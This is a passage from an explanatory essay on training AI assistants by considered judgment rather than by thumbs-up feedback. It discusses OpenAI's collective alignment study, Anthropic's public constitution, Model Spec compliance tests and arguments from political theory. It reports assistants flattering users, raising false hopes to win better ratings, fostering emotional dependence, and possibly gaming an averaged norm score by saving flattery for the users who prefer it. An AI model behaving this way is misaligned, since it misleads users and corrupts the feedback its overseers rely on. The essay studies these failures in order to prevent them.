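The researchers then had GPT‑5 Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers, rank the same responses by applying the Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement by pairs, a typical participant agreed with the model on nearly five of the six pairs in a ranking of four responses. Two random rankings would agree on three on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

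The 80% agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't directly measure public support for the Spec. OpenAI had already trained GPT‑5 Thinking on human preference data, and it acknowledges that this probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules. The model may have agreed with participants partly because of that training rather than the Spec's content. Having the same model rank the responses without the Spec would help separate the two effects.

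The figure is also weak evidence about flattery. The researchers built their prompts around twelve of the Spec's principles, including "Be empathetic" and "Express uncertainty," but not the rule against sycophancy.

### From rankings to amendments

OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposed amendments. In the automated method, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements and suggested new wording for the Spec. The researchers kept the suggestions that brought Spec-based rankings closer to participants' rankings. In the other method, a researcher proposed changes after reading through participants' preferences, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported those changes. The researcher noticed subtleties that the automated method missed, such as participants' concern with an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but no researcher could read through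 the responses of a much larger group.

Both methods infer a general rule from opinions about particular answers. Participants who prefer a response that gives both sides of a dispute about taxes might want both sides of every political question, or only of questions on which experts disagree. OpenAI did not ask its participants about the final proposals, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant.

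OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally and adopted some as amendments. In its notes on the September 2025 revision, it credits the study with several improvements. The company was less willing to change rules with higher authority, so participants had the most influence over defaults that users could already change.

OpenAI held back in two areas, which appear to be erotica and political persuasion aimed at particular groups. Its reasons concern effects that participants could not see in a single answer. A person ranking one persuasive message has no particular reason to think about a campaign that sends a million, each adapted to its reader. Participants judged erotica without having to consider children's safety or whether some users would become emotionally reliant on the assistant. Reviewers also had to consider whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended.

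These are reasonable grounds for caution, but OpenAI could have put them to participants. Some might have changed their minds about political persuasion after hearing about mass campaigns, and others might have proposed a limit that the reviewers hadn't thought of. Because participants never heard the objections, the study can't show whether the public would have agreed with the company's decision. OpenAI concludes that "more deliberation and expert input is needed" before it makes more consequential changes.

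### Collecting criteria as well as rankings

Rankings show which answer people prefer but not why. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the criteria that participants in the same study rated or wrote. For each prompt, participants saw six criteria for a good response, such as presenting arguments on both sides. They rated each from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After the researchers removed unclear and irrelevant entries, the collection had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

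One prompt came from an imaginary manager who thought women were too emotional to lead and wanted to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants wanted the assistant to warn about the legal risks and to challenge the stereotype. Some also wanted it to state a moral objection, while others wanted a neutral tone that neither scolded nor applauded the manager.

Hitzig and colleagues turned the criteria into a score for any new response. Each criterion that the response satisfies contributes

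average rating × *n*<sup>1/4</sup>,

where *n* is the number of people who rated it. They add up the contributions and divide by the highest total a response could achieve. Taking the fourth root gives criteria with more raters extra weight, but much less than in proportion to their number. If 16 people rate a criterion 5 on average, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10. If one person writes a criterion and rates it 10, it also contributes 10, since participants did not see or rate one another's additions. The score therefore depends on a choice about how much one person's strong feeling should count against many people's milder ones, just as counting thumbs-up ratings does. The difference is that Hitzig and colleagues published their formula and data, so anyone can try another rule.

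The researchers tested the scores on 140 of the prompts, with new responses and 982 people, 297 of whom had not been in the original study. Given two responses, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the combined ranking of everyone who saw a prompt on about 75% of pairs.

A score can predict a group's ranking more accurately than an individual's because individuals disagree. If 65% of people prefer answer A to answer B, even a method that always identifies the majority's favorite will be wrong for 35% of them. The responses were also versions of the same original answer, so the differences between them may have been small. Still, 60% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The criteria are more useful for finding out what a group values than for predicting what a particular user will like.

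The researchers also made a shorter version, for which language models and human reviewers selected two to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. It matched the group's rankings about as well as the full set, but it leaves out some of the disagreement. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted the relevant Islamic context. The short version includes neither criterion, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants.

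The rankings and criteria are closer to considered judgments than thumbs-up ratings are. Participants had time, saw competing answers and gave reasons, but experts did not brief them and no one replied to their reasons. The results are not deliberated norms, because participants did not talk with one another. OpenAI used formulas and staff decisions to combine individual opinions, and the main deliberation took place among its employees.

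### Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution

Anthropic calls its written norms for Claude a constitution. In 2022, its researchers introduced constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a list of principles. A model then uses the principles to choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns from those choices. With this method, it is fairly easy to test how the results change when someone else writes the list.

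In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be broadly representative, what rules an AI should follow. They published the work as *Collective Constitutional AI*. Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote to agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can submit their own for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each.

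The software found two groups of participants with different voting patterns. The researchers kept statements that had broad support in both groups, combined similar ones, and reworded them as principles that a model could use to compare answers. By their estimate, the resulting constitution shared about half its concepts and values with the one Anthropic's staff had written. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

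The researchers then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models scored about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people who chatted with them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public version showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. The two models had similar political leanings.

The experiment showed that a company can train a working assistant on rules the public helped write, without making it less capable. It also showed that two quite different sets of rules can produce similar models. Some of the differing principles may rarely affect an answer, and the models shared much of their other training. People who rewrite half of a company's rules may therefore change the assistant's behavior less than they expect.

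Participants could see other people's statements but couldn't reply to them or question their writers. Their views were instead combined by voting, with a rule that favored agreement between the two groups. This rule protects a smaller group from being outvoted on what goes into the constitution, but it also drops divisive proposals that people might have settled by talking. In 2024, Anthropic added a principle about disability rights from the public version to Claude's own constitution.

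### Reliance that a user would endorse

In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude, which explains the company's reasons as well as its rules. Anthropic staff wrote the text, with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Claude helps turn it into training material by writing conversations to which the constitution applies and ranking possible responses.

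Anthropic addresses engagement more directly in this text than OpenAI does in the October 2025 Spec. It tells Claude not to flatter people and not to try to increase engagement or reliance that doesn't serve their real interests. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because they get something of value and not because they feel compelled to.

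Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case Claude can simply provide it. If the person has said they want to become a better programmer, Claude should take that into account. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares that they have other people to turn to.

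This standard depends on each user's own considered judgment instead of a rule that a majority has approved, so two people could make the same request and properly get different treatment. But Claude usually has to guess what a person would think on reflection, and a model that had learned to please people might guess that they would endorse whatever kept them talking. Anthropic could check some of these guesses by asking users weeks later whether they were glad they had relied on Claude.

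### How well models follow the rules

OpenAI now publishes a general test of whether its models follow the Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) divided the Spec into 225 specific requirements and tested them with 596 short conversations. The model being tested responds to each conversation, and GPT‑5 Thinking grades the response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using the Spec and a short note on what compliance means in that case. A median grade of 6 or 7 counts as compliant.

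| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT‑4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT‑5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT‑5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT‑5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT‑5.4 Thinking | 87% |

OpenAI's models evidently follow the Spec better than they did in GPT‑4o's time, although part of the measured improvement comes from testing older models against rules that OpenAI wrote after training them. Compliance did not clearly improve after GPT‑5 Thinking. That model's two-point lead over GPT‑5.4 Thinking amounts to about 12 conversations and could be due to chance.

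These percentages don't estimate how often ChatGPT breaks the rules in daily use, because Guo and Wolfe did not weight the conversations by how common or important each situation is, and they mostly chose simple, everyday scenarios without attempts to trick the model. They recommend using the scores to compare models and not taking the absolute values too seriously.

The overall score could also hide the kind of fault that made OpenAI withdraw the GPT‑4o update. The 596 conversations cover 225 requirements, an average of fewer than three each. If five conversations tested for flattery and a new model failed all five after its predecessor had passed them, the overall score would fall by less than one percentage point, and a slight improvement elsewhere would hide the drop. OpenAI says it also uses more targeted tests for sycophancy, but its recent system cards have not included those scores.

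The choice of grader also matters because GPT‑5 Thinking was both the grader and the highest-scoring model. A model that misreads a rule when it answers may misread it the same way when it grades. Guo and Wolfe reduced this risk by writing sample responses, having people label them as compliant or not, and investigating cases where the grader disagreed with the labels. This checks whether the grader applies the rules as OpenAI's staff understand them, but not whether other people would understand them the same way.

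Independent researchers have also compared models with their developers' published rules. *SpecEval (2025)* reports that significant gaps remain, and cites the April 2025 update as an example of a model that departed from OpenAI's specification. Researchers can make this comparison only because OpenAI had put the rule in writing.

### Who has the last word

OpenAI and Anthropic each write the rules for their own models, train the models and decide on releases. OpenAI compares the Spec to a written constitution, which needs interpretation and rulings when unforeseen cases arise. In a constitutional democracy, however, courts that are independent of the government can rule against it. A user who thinks ChatGPT has broken the rule against flattery can complain to OpenAI, but no outside body can require the company to change the model.

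OpenAI also decides what its rules mean. In the collective alignment study, the company described its reviewers as having access to the "gold-standard intended interpretation" of the Spec. Members of the public who think "constructive feedback" requires much less praise than the haiku example contains would be wrong by this standard, even if most users agreed with them, although it is reasonable to ask the people who wrote a rule what they intended.

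The company can also change a rule that its models break. OpenAI writes that when training accidentally teaches behavior contrary to the Spec, it works "either to adjust behavior or the Model Spec" until the two match. Sometimes the rule is at fault, and revising it corrects the mistake. But if a future model flattered people and they loved it, OpenAI could also restore compliance by weakening the rule against flattery.

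It would at least be hard to do this secretly. Since February 2025, OpenAI has kept versions of the Spec in a public repository, so critics can compare the wording across versions. They may have to look for changes themselves, because the company said at the time that it would stop writing a blog post about every update. A change in training without a change in wording would be harder to detect, since outsiders would have to infer it from the model's behavior.

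Once a model is available, anyone with access can look for such changes by running the same 596 public test conversations, and can question OpenAI's grades. Before release, OpenAI controls who can test the model and decides whether a low score justifies holding it back.

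## Whether considered judgment should overrule user feedback

OpenAI and Anthropic instruct their assistants, in written rules, not to flatter people, even those who would enjoy it. An assistant following such a rule will sometimes give users an answer they rate lower. A company needs a good reason to do that to adults who know what they like. Political theorists and economists worked on the general problem long before chatbots existed.

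### The market and the forum

Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, contrasts markets, where people choose privately without giving reasons, with forums, where they defend their proposals in public before anyone decides. Elster accepts that consumers should get what they choose, but only to the extent that the choice affects no one else. If it affects other people, they may object, and it is no longer enough that the chooser likes the result.

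A thumbs-up resembles a purchase, since users give it privately and without explaining why. If it affected only that user's assistant, Elster's principle would mostly support following it. But training on it changes the assistant for everyone. Some replies also affect people outside the conversation, such as a sister the user is quarreling with. The principle therefore supports public discussion of an assistant's default behavior and its effects on third parties. It gives little reason to interfere with someone who chooses flattery through a personal setting.

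Elster's second argument applies even to that person. What is available to people can shape what they prefer, as with the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Under a rule that counts only preferences, keeping grapes from the fox would be no loss. Habit and conformity can also shape preferences, so a user who has spent a year with an agreeable assistant may find candor rude, just as someone used to a blunt assistant might find warmth fake. Elster admits he has no positive account of what makes a preference a person's own, so his argument gives reason to doubt preferences but no test for which ones to discard.

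Public discussion is supposed to improve preferences because people can't defend a policy to others merely by saying it is good for themselves. Elster is sympathetic to this idea but raises seven objections. One is that time usually runs out before everyone agrees, so discussion can only supplement the counting of preferences. Another is that random errors in people's private preferences may partly cancel out, whereas discussion can lead a whole group into the same mistake. This would favor thumbs-up ratings over a forum if users' errors were random. But the experiments by Sharma and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues found a mild bias toward agreement with the user, and a shared bias doesn't cancel out when a company adds up millions of ratings.

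### Laundering preferences

Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, starts from a harder case, a sadist who enjoys other people's suffering. A common solution is to give the victims rights that no amount of enjoyment can override. Goodin proposes to "launder" preferences by removing those that should not count before adding up the rest.

Goodin argues in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, the book that contains the chapter, that people do much of this themselves. They have several sets of preferences and express the more public-spirited ones when they decide as citizens. For example, voters tend to reward politicians for improvements in the national economy rather than in their own finances, and they support projects that will bring benefits only after their deaths. This would explain how a user can enjoy flattery and still support a rule against it.

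If people don't launder their own preferences enough, Goodin would let officials disregard some of those preferences. This is meant to be milder than ordinary paternalism in two ways. Officials appeal to other preferences the person actually has, not to "true interests" the person would reject. They also only leave a vote uncounted, without forcing anyone to act differently. Goodin also wants the public to be able to hold officials accountable afterward if it doesn't come to approve of what they did.

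The two softening features carry over well to training. A company can exclude thumbs-up ratings for flattery from its training data because the same users say they want to hear about faults in their work, and those users can still ask for praise. The check afterward carries over badly because users can't vote out a company's managers. They can leave, but the company will record their departure as lost engagement, which may push it to bring back the flattery.

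### When more use means less welfare

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why a company can misread its users even if it only wants to make them happy. They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been right.

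In their model, a user goes through a series of items, such as posts or videos. The user has a reflective self, which decides whether to visit and when to leave, and an impulsive self, which reacts faster. After each item, there is a probability *p* that the impulsive self moves on to the next one before the reflective self can decide to stop. The researchers call *p* the content's "moreishness." There is also a probability *q* that the reflective self is still interested. While that interest lasts, each item is worth *v* on average, and afterward it is worth nothing. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. On average, then,

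items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit the user wants, and the second covers the time after that, when the user would rather have left. A user who expects a negative net value doesn't visit.

Suppose an item is worth 2 and costs 1. The table compares ways of changing the product.

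| Version (illustration) | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Original (*q* = 1/2, *p* = 0) | 2 | 2 |
| More moreish (*p* = 1/2) | 3 | 1 |
| Much more moreish (*p* = 2/3) | 4 | 0 |
| Interest lasts longer (*q* = 2/3) | 3 | 3 |
| Interest lasts much longer (*q* = 3/4) | 4 | 4 |

The two versions with four items per visit would score the same in an A/B test that counted items, although one is worth nothing to the user and the other is worth twice as much as the original. If the company kept raising *p*, engagement would rise steadily until *p* passed 2/3, then collapse because the user would quit. The company would find no warning of this in the data.

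The qualities that make an item hard to leave may also make it better, so Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that a company should remove everything tempting. Suppose that an item's value rises with its moreishness, *p*, and equals 2 + 2*p*. The net value of a visit then peaks at 3 when *p* is 1/2, and falls to zero when *p* is about 0.84 and the user goes through more than seven items. A company that maximized engagement would go far past the peak, but one that eliminated all temptation would also make users worse off. Warmth in an assistant may likewise help users up to a point and harm them beyond it.

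The model only partly fits assistants. It describes a feed in which one item leads straight to the next, but people usually have to type something to continue a conversation with a chatbot. The closest match is a companion app that responds to a goodbye by trying to keep the user talking. Kleinberg and colleagues also choose to treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual ones, so their results describe what happens when impulse and reflection conflict but can't establish that reflection should take priority. Even if it should, the reflective self is the user's own, so the model is a good argument for finding out what users think on reflection but doesn't justify letting a panel of strangers decide for them.

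### Objections to overruling users

An adult who gets undeserved praise for a poem usually harms nobody, and a company that withholds the praise is acting as though it knows better. Elster considers a sharper version of this paternalism objection, that people seeking power would misuse any institution that could discard preferences. A company might discard ratings that favor flattery this year and ratings that punish advertising the next, each time citing the good of its users.

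The best reply is that discarding a rating is much milder than refusing a request. If the rule against flattery is only a default, as in OpenAI's Model Spec, the poet can turn it off with a one-sentence instruction. A company can also reduce the risk of misuse by publishing which ratings it discards and why. This reply doesn't justify rules that users can't turn off, such as limits on emotional reliance. For those, a company needs evidence of serious harm or of effects on other people. It should also answer users who still disagree after reflection, as some defenders of GPT-4o did.

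Another objection is that few people deliberate, and many of them won't have to live with the result. Elster warns that people who will give a lot of time to politics come disproportionately from privileged groups, and that some take part because they want power. Random selection and pay help, but a weekend of discussion still puts many people off. But the users who press feedback buttons are also few, and they aren't selected to be representative either.

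The point about living with the result is harder to answer. Someone who has never used a chatbot gives up nothing by supporting a rule that makes it colder toward a housebound widower. Such detachment helps when users' wishes conflict with other people's interests, which is why judges shouldn't have a stake in their cases, but it makes it harder to judge how much comfort a lonely person should get from a machine. A panel on that subject should include many people who rely on chatbots for company, and some who used to.

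The organizers of a forum also choose its questions. Elster points out that voting theory takes the list of alternatives as given, so it doesn't address agenda manipulation. A/B tests have the same weakness as forums, since users can react only to versions the company has built. But a badly framed forum can do more damage, because the company can present the result as public consent.

Elster adds that a group may sincerely come to believe that the arrangement it profits from is the only way to serve the common good. A company that makes money from daily use could likewise convince itself that daily use is the best evidence that its product is helpful. The company would find it harder to build that belief into a forum if an outside body set the agenda and participants could add proposals.

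Norms are also too general to determine most replies, as the Model Spec's haiku example showed, but they can still narrow the choice. If a norm rules out two of ten possible answers, user feedback can help choose among the other eight.

The strongest reason to limit deliberated norms is that users know things no panel can, such as when a particular answer has ignored their instructions. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train a model on users' follow-up messages. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the model ignores the instruction, and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The method recalculates how likely each word of the original answer is given this message, and training discourages the words that have become less likely.

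A company can use user feedback for some questions and considered judgment for others. Users are the best authorities on what they asked for and what happened when they followed the advice. They are less reliable on whether an assistant should tell them what they hope to hear. The two kinds of feedback can be difficult to separate, because users send corrections both when an answer is wrong and when they mistakenly believe it is. A model that learns from every correction may learn to back down when it is right, so someone has to decide which ones it should learn from.

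### Asking users again later

Companies would have less reason to overrule users if they could learn what users think on reflection. One approach is to collect ratings after people know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an immediate rating depends partly on the user's forecast of the outcome, which the assistant can influence, so an assistant can get a better rating by raising false hopes. In the paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, software simulates what would happen after the user acts on the advice and shows the rater this outcome before they rate.

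The researchers trained two versions of a small Llama 3 model as shopping assistants, one on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. A larger model gave these ratings in place of humans. The researchers then tested both versions on 200 people, who had to find a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants asked the assistant questions, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. After that, buyers could return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

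| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that saw only the first rating would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant, and might have chosen the worse one. The users changed their own minds once they had one more fact, so no panel had to overrule them. This was about as easy as a hindsight rating can be, because the product either met the requirement or didn't, and participants found out at once. But someone who takes an assistant's advice about a quarrel may never learn what would have happened otherwise.

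Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected delayed ratings of people's ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their browser extension, BITE, prompts the user to rate a conversation when it concerns something they may act on, such as travel or shopping. If the user later opens an email that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, BITE shows the old conversation and prompts the user to rate it again. Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

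Participants changed their trust rating 40 times, 32 of them downward. One participant had relied on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy and confidently emailed it to colleagues, one of whom replied that the policy had been repealed. The repeated questions made another participant more aware of how often the chatbot affirmed whatever they said.

With eight participants, the study is more a test of the method than evidence about users in general. Trust was the only one of five qualities with a statistically significant change (*p* = 0.045), and if the five were independent, there would be about a one in five chance of at least one such result by luck. The method is also intrusive because BITE has to read people's chats and email, although it keeps browsing records on their computers unless they agree to share them. Participants gave a second rating for only 71 of 182 conversations, so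 a company using delayed ratings would again have to consider which users respond.

### What people say they want to see

A company can also ask people directly what they want more of. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared this approach with relying on engagement on Twitter, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users. One was the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm, which ranked by predicted engagement, would have shown the user. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

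Overall, people wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Those political tweets expressed much more anger, and the partisan ones left readers feeling worse about the other side. Twitter's internal tests had found that the same algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted from political content.

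The researchers then built a third timeline for each person from the tweets that person had said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same.

This drawback could carry over to assistants. A man who has fought with his sister might sincerely say he wants advice that supports him, and asking him more carefully wouldn't bring her point of view into the conversation. The same problem is a reason to prefer a forum for some questions, since stated preferences are still private, and nobody has to defend them to the people they affect.

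The result may partly reflect the small supply of tweets. There were only about twenty per person to choose from, about half of them selected for engagement, and readers might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They gave their opinions on the spot, so these were not considered judgments.

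Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the less hostile of two tweets higher when a person wanted both equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing people's exposure to their own side. A norm against hostility therefore improved the timeline without overruling anyone's stated preference. A company could likewise use a norm against flattery to choose between answers that users like equally, but the norm would have no effect when users liked the flattering answer more.

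### When satisfaction tracks dependence

OpenAI has promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should filter out replies that people enjoy and soon regret. It may not filter out dependence. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that emotional support from AI is path-dependent, meaning that using it makes people more likely to use it again. A chatbot is always available and consistent, while friends are less predictable, and companies add features that keep people coming back. After a year, a user might say truthfully that the chatbot is their best source of support, partly because they have stopped calling their friends and their preferences have adapted to what is available.

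Kirk and colleagues found some evidence of this within a month. They tracked whether each participant came to like the AI more or less and to want it more or less, using sadness when conversations ended as the measure of wanting. In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern the researchers consider a sign of dependence. Because both trends are noisy, some people would show this pattern by chance, so the comparison between randomly assigned versions of the AI is better evidence. About one additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. When the conversations were also about emotional topics instead of politics, it was one for every 11.

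If a company asked these participants how much they had enjoyed today's conversation, they would report less enjoyment as the month went on, but if it asked whether they would miss the assistant, their answers would suggest growing satisfaction. Counting return visits is no more reliable. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) described behavior suggesting that how often people turn to a chatbot may indicate dependence better than how long they stay. A company that switched from counting hours to counting daily visits might therefore be choosing a measure more closely linked to dependence.

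There is no agreed level at which emotional reliance becomes excessive. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) notes that in research on AI advice, people rely too much if they accept a wrong or harmful answer. Because comfort can't be wrong in the same way, the paper looks for patterns in conversations, such as whether the reliance has become compulsive or excludes other people. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) proposes that reliance can preserve a person's autonomy when they freely choose the guidance, direct it toward their own goals and evaluate it before acting.

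These criteria are more informative than a satisfaction score, but they still require a norm. Someone must decide that losing touch with friends is bad even for a user who says they are happy. That is a judgment about how people should live, and users, their families and the company may reasonably disagree about it.

### Four uses of a norm

How far a norm overrules users depends on where the company applies it. The weakest method is to make the norm one score among several, because enough user approval can always outweigh it. In the earlier illustration, a candid answer had a norm score of 0.9 and a feedback score of 0.4, and a flattering one had 0.6 and 0.8. The flattering answer wins once the weight on feedback exceeds 0.75.

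A company could instead require a norm score of at least 0.8. It would then reject the flattering answer at any feedback weight, even 100, because it would never compare that answer's feedback score with the candid answer's. Feedback would still help choose among answers that meet the minimum.

This protection depends on measuring the norm score well. If the scores contained random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 2% of flattering answers would reach 0.8 by mistake, and about 16% of candid ones would fall below it. If certain phrases caused the errors, training would teach the model to flatter with those phrases, because flattery that gets past the minimum still earns the highest feedback score. A minimum therefore makes errors in the norm score more important, and the company would have to keep checking the score against people's judgments.

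It also matters whether the minimum applies to every answer or to an average. *Beyond Feeling Better* suggests training with limits by a standard method called Lagrangian relaxation. For this example, the score would be

feedback score + λ × (norm score − 0.8).

In the usual form of the method, software raises λ while the model scores below the limit and lowers λ when the model scores above it. The candid answer scores higher overall once λ exceeds 4/3. Staff no longer have to guess the right weight, but the software typically enforces the limit on average. A model that was candid two thirds of the time and flattering the rest would have an average norm score of exactly 0.8. If it could tell which users liked flattery most, it could save the flattery for them. Setting a limit for each group of users would help only if the company knew which groups to check.

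A norm can also serve as a release veto. The company tests the finished model and refuses to launch it if, say, more than 5% of its answers to a fixed set of messages are flattering, even if it did well in the A/B test. This can catch faults that arise from a combination of harmless-looking changes, as OpenAI suspects happened in April 2025. But a veto comes late, when a delay is expensive, and engineers still have to work out how to fix the model. It also adds little protection if the test scores answers the same way training did.

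The remaining use of considered judgment is to decide which feedback counts, and this use is the closest to Goodin's laundering. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns from users' reactions, a language model checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result before scoring it. Sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the assistant's effort don't qualify. A similar rule for heart reactions to farewells might have prevented Meta's assistant from developing its habit of saying goodbye.

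Such a rule removes ambiguous feedback but not sincere mistakes. If someone reads a flattering review of their business plan and replies, "This is exactly right," their feedback is clear but may be mistaken. To exclude it, the company would need a stricter rule, such as ignoring people's immediate ratings of comments on their own work. That rule would also discard ratings from users who rewarded honest criticism.

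These uses call for different amounts of public involvement. Staff can reasonably decide alone that sarcasm isn't praise, since few users would object to having their sarcasm understood. A minimum or a veto can block an answer no matter how many users prefer it, so the company has more to justify. It could ask a representative group to discuss several dozen sample replies and decide which are unacceptable, then set the minimum to reject those replies and allow the rest. The group wouldn't have to understand reward models or choose a number like 0.8, and outsiders could check whether the company had applied the group's decisions.
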